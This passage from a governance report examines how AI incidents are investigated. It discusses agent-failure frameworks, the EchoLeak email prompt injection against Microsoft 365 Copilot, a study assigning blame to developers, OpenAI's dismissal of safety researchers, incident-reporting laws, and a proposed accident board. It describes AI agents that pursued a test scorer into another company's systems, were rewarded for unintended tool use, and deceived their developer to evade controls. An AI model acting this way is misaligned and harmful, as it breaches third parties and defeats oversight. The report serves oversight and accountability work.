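- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, its standing instructions, and the surrounding software that connects it to tools.
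- **Contextual factors** come from the particular situation, such as an unclear task, a tool with a security flaw, or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in how the agent noticed information, understood it, chose what to do or carried it out. The authors use the term without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The surrounding software did not filter out the instructions (a system factor), the assistant had access to the inbox where the email arrived (a contextual factor), and it obeyed the instructions (a cognitive factor). Public information does not show whether the assistant mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as malicious and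 obeyed anyway, and these two explanations might call for different fixes.

Investigators need three kinds of records to answer questions like this. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and its software, including the model's written reasoning. System documentation includes the exact model version and a log of changes to its training and software. Tool records cover what the agent could do with each tool, what it attempted and what errors occurred. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting non-sensitive details in the incident report and keeping complete records for investigators who ask. They also want investigators of serious incidents to have access to the same model version to rerun events.

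A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, and logs expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for nothing to be stored.

Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as a model from aviation but do not match their factors to its levels. The table below shows one way to match them, using the attack on Hugging Face.

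| Agent factor | Example from the attack | Nearest HFACS level | What an investigator still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive error | Agents pursued the test's scorer into another company's systems | Unsafe acts | Whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before |
| Contextual | Impossible tasks and a flawed package service | Preconditions | Who checked the tasks and the environment |
| System | Training that rewarded unintended use of tools | Preconditions | Who set the rewards and reviewed the results |
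| None | Resuming the tests on 7 July | Unsafe supervision | Who approved it, and what they knew |
| None | Little monitoring of research work | Organisational influences | Who set the priorities for monitoring |

System factors could arguably go under organisational influences, because a company decides how to train its models. But an investigator can describe a faulty reward in full without mentioning any manager's decision. The framework has no category for supervision or management, so an investigator could complete it perfectly and still record nothing about the upper half of the hierarchy. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log every change to a model, and it would help if each entry also recorded the post of whoever approved the change and the evidence they had seen.

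### How many workplace incidents are the developers' fault?

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to measure the developers' share of responsibility across many incidents. They compared 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as "imaginative" and "practical", in four steps:

1. They took 1,256 incidents from a public database and used an AI model to pick out the 286 that had happened at work.
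2. They matched 214 of these to particular tasks, such as legal research. Because one incident can involve several tasks, this gave 482 cases of a task going wrong.
3. They asked the AI model whether the system had shown the opposite of a trait that surveyed workers wanted for the task, and whether the incident would have happened otherwise. In 179 of the 214 incidents, or 83.6 per cent, such a mismatch had contributed. These incidents covered 378 of the task cases.
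4. They compared the workers' wishes with those of surveyed developers. If the developers preferred the unwanted trait, the researchers attributed the case to developers. If both groups wanted the same thing, they attributed it to other causes.

The study attributes 73.6 per cent of the mismatched cases to developers and 26.4 per cent to other causes, although its own counts, 293 and 85 out of 378, give 77.5 and 22.5 per cent. This discrepancy does not affect the general result, which does depend on what "developers" means. The 197 people surveyed were American engineers in non-managerial jobs, and the study did not select them for having built the systems in the incidents. It attributes a case to developers if engineers like these would have preferred the trait that caused the trouble, which is weak evidence about why a particular company built a particular product.

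The traits are also loosely defined. The most common mismatch, in 58.8 per cent of the cases, was a "basic" system when workers wanted a "precise" one. Almost any tool that makes a factual mistake will look not precise enough afterwards, so the finding may partly restate that something went wrong. The AI model's classifications agreed closely with the researchers' own, but for the later steps the researchers were judging answers the model had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree.

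The study's rule also leaves out the people who used the systems. In the legal cases, AI tools fabricated court decisions and lawyers submitted them. The researchers trace these incidents to the tools' tendency to fabricate, but a lawyer who cites a decision without looking it up has also failed at a basic part of the job.

An example from De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues suggests that "developers" is too broad a category. Amazon used software to judge the drivers in its Flex delivery programme and to dismiss some of them with little human review. An engineer said that people inside the company thought the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". The researchers acknowledge that developers' choices reflect their employers' priorities. An engineer may have written the rule that dismissed a driver for being late, but managers probably decided to let software dismiss people,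 and the researchers count both as design.

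## Who should investigate an AI company, and with what powers?

An investigator who wants to know which managers let a risky practice continue needs internal messages, meeting minutes and frank interviews. The company usually holds this evidence and can decide who sees it, unless the investigator has the legal power to demand it.

### Five kinds of investigator

The table below compares the company with four kinds of outsider. It describes arrangements in the United States and uses the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as its model for an accident board.

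| Investigator | Who sets the mandate | Power to compel records and testimony | Protection for witnesses | Levels it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Its executives or board | Over its own staff, as their employer | Company policy, which the company itself applies | Usually those below whoever commissioned the inquiry |
| Invited outside body | An agreement with the company | None | None of its own | Those the agreement covers |
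| Regulator or auditor | Statute, or a contract for some auditors | Regulators often have it, within their subject | Whistleblower laws | The company, and sometimes individual managers |
| Legislature or court | A committee's majority, or the claims in a lawsuit | Subpoena | Rules against self-incrimination; Congress can grant immunity | A legislature: any level, including government. A court: the parties |
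| Accident board | Statute | Subpoena | Limits on using its reports in court | Front line to regulator |

A company that investigates itself knows its own work and can judge relatively senior people. BP's second review of the Texas City explosion, for example, recommended dismissing four managers. But an internal review rarely examines the executives who commissioned it.

Regulators can demand records, but only for certain purposes. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so its investigators might ask whether a developer misled customers about its safeguards without asking who restarted a test. Auditors check a company against a written standard, so a company that follows a bad procedure for escalating warnings may well pass.

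A court hears only the claims that litigants bring. A legislature can investigate almost anything, including the government's own regulators, but the political party that controls a committee normally decides whom to summon.

Congress wrote the National Transportation Safety Board's mandate, so the board doesn't have to negotiate one with the company it is investigating. It can't fine anyone or enforce its recommendations, and US law bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in a damages suit. After the fatal Uber crash, it criticised several levels, from the safety operator up to Arizona's transport department, which would have been much harder for an investigator working by agreement with Uber.

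### The dismissals at OpenAI

The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who examined the Hugging Face attack relied on help from OpenAI's employees but could not protect them. Five weeks after they published their findings, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

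People at OpenAI had already disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would get too little access, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the agents' records.

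On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and Balesni says its investigators suspected Greenblatt. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

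The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with him.

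OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI added that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did.

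Outsiders can't settle this dispute on the available evidence. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate a suspected leak, and employers often keep such cases private. The theory that OpenAI was punishing people for helping METR does not obviously explain Wang's dismissal. But part of OpenAI's account is hard to follow. Wang says the company told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, using access she had asked it to remove. Its spokeswoman, however, told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

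Even if OpenAI was right about all three, this was a poor arrangement for an inquiry. The company under investigation employed the witnesses, decided how they could communicate with the investigators, and judged whether they had broken its rules. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but the risk is real, because an investigator without access to internal messages depends on employees to say what is missing.

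Such employees have limited protection. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Neither clearly protects an employee who reports the same concern to a private organisation such as METR.

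### What invited assessors may examine now

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The three researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal to back out of this promise, but on 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The terms of these agreements are narrower than what Altman promised.

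Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team, six people working inside OpenAI for four months. METR and Redwood had three people there for six days. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside models.

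The announced assessments cover useful subjects, but none is about who approves a test or answers a warning. The assessors are also unlikely to come across such evidence by accident. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

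Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), greatly limit the testimony it can publish. For example, Apollo could publish an engineer's claim that a manager had ignored an alarm only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. This rule protects people from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of evidence against its own managers. Apollo did secure two valuable concessions: OpenAI may not demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement.

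Anthropic told its employees that they should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. Sharing is therefore the default at Anthropic, whereas employees usually need permission first, as they may at OpenAI.

### How far public inquiries have got

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the dismissals and OpenAI's security incidents. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports their claim that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

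This would be specific evidence that executives knew of the weakness and that the schedule influenced their response. Neither August report contains such evidence. But the lawmakers relied on a report in The New York Times, so readers of their letter have the executives' words at third hand. An investigator would need to get the original messages and ask whether the two employees meant the kind of test that went wrong in July.

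The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, dated 31 August, had not mentioned these warnings. They asked 11 new sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply, but a committee can use a subpoena to obtain the warnings themselves and question the executives under oath.

Inquiries with more formal powers have begun. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. A parliamentary hearing in Australia concerns the Medicare portal. Australian legislators would struggle to force an executive in San Francisco to testify, so they may learn more about how their own officials protected the portal than about the developer's decisions.

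State attorneys general may have a way to reach OpenAI's board besides California's lawsuit. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the attorneys general obtained commitments about these safety and security decisions when OpenAI restructured, and that OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the decisions. If so, the attorneys general could ask the nonprofit's directors what they knew about the events of May, June and July. However, the attorneys general may read the commitments more narrowly than the group does.

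### What the law requires after an incident

A government can investigate an incident only if it knows about it. Toner (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no current frontier AI policy would have required anyone to alert the public or a government about the attack. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed this on a focus on product releases that neglects companies' internal use of unreleased models.

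Serious events can fall outside the reporting rule in California's SB 53. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) sets out the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law sets a very high threshold for that term. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count before any harm occurs, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

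Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. A lawyer could argue that the agents' deceptions met the last definition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The lawyer would still have to prove that the deceptions increased catastrophic risk. The earlier signs at OpenAI, such as the message board that responders found in June, would almost certainly not have qualified. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, which other high-risk industries track routinely.

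When an incident qualifies, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law requires the report to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, so a company could comply without mentioning any manager's decisions.

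New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopted California's definition. An earlier version had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report. The faster deadline will help officials respond, but a company can't learn much about its own management in that time.

The European Union asks for more analysis. Developers can voluntarily sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and provide a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs and any failure of safeguards. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. This may be an exception to Toner's claim, but it is unclear how the rule applies to an unreleased model in an internal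 test.

The European code also requires companies to define who is responsible for managing serious risks, from the people running a project to those overseeing it at the top. An investigator could compare these responsibilities with what people did. But the code does not require the company to make that comparison in its incident report, so the company can end its root-cause analysis at a failed safeguard without identifying who decided to rely on it.

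The simplest improvement would be to require companies to keep evidence of decisions and hand it over. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving records of oversight, approvals and escalation as well as technical logs, because these may show whether governance contributed to an incident. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to preserve the record of who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person had read. A regulator could obtain that record without first deciding whether the approval was a mistake.

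### An accident board for AI

A standing board could investigate the few incidents serious enough to justify compulsory powers. Congress would have to define those incidents more broadly than California did, so that the board could investigate when a model escaped but nobody was hurt. The board would need access to internal messages as well as model logs, and it would have to report on management decisions and the regulator's conduct.

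The United States had a weaker version for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. It combined government officials with industry experts and had no subpoena power. In 2024 it criticised Microsoft's security culture after hackers linked to China broke into the company's email service, and it called on the chief executive and directors to act. So even a board without compulsory powers can extend its findings to a company's leadership if the company cooperates. But in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another hacking campaign. A board that has to criticise powerful companies and officials needs a firmer legal basis.

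Other proposals would supply some of the information such a board needs. Toner suggests adapting the "resident examiners" who work inside large banks for regulators. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and an anonymous, voluntary database for other incidents, modelled on NASA's aviation database. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. An insurer could get evidence this way without a subpoena, because the company wants its claim paid. But the insurer would learn nothing about incidents that lead to no claim, and it might care more about which policy covers the loss than about who ignored a warning.

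AI developers will object that a board could leak their secrets. This is a serious concern about model designs, which even Anthropic keeps from METR, but a much weaker reason to withhold evidence about management. An investigator can read the message approving a restart without learning how the model works, and a law could make it a crime to disclose the technical details investigators do need.

Finding qualified investigators may be harder. The people who understand these systems mostly work for the developers or for a small group of evaluators that depend on them for access. The METR investigation showed the limits of using AI to make up for a lack of staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The NTSB deals with a similar shortage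 by letting manufacturers and operators contribute technical staff, but not lawyers, under its direction, which gives companies some influence over the technical findings. For findings about managers, a board could rely more on people who can interview witnesses and read corporate records, who are much easier to find.

An accident board can also be slow. The NTSB took three years to report on the Fitzgerald collision, while METR published within about seven weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a technical report that took three years would describe obsolete models. A board could publish the basic facts within weeks and issue urgent recommendations before its final report, as the NTSB already does. Its findings about authority would stay relevant longer than its technical findings,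 because confusion over who may stop a test can persist through several generations of models.

Criminal proceedings are the hardest problem. The NTSB hands the lead to the FBI when the attorney general, after consulting the board's chairman, concludes that an intentional crime may have caused an accident. When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, it does something that would be a crime if a person did it, though perhaps no person intended it. If prosecutors took over every such case, an AI investigation board would have little left to investigate.

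Congress could let the board compel testimony and forbid prosecutors from using it against the witness, but this protection can undermine a later prosecution. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under such a promise in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A board should therefore consult prosecutors before compelling testimony from the few people they might want to charge. The promise would be worth making to most on-call engineers. It would shield executives less, because prosecutors could still use documents they had obtained independently.
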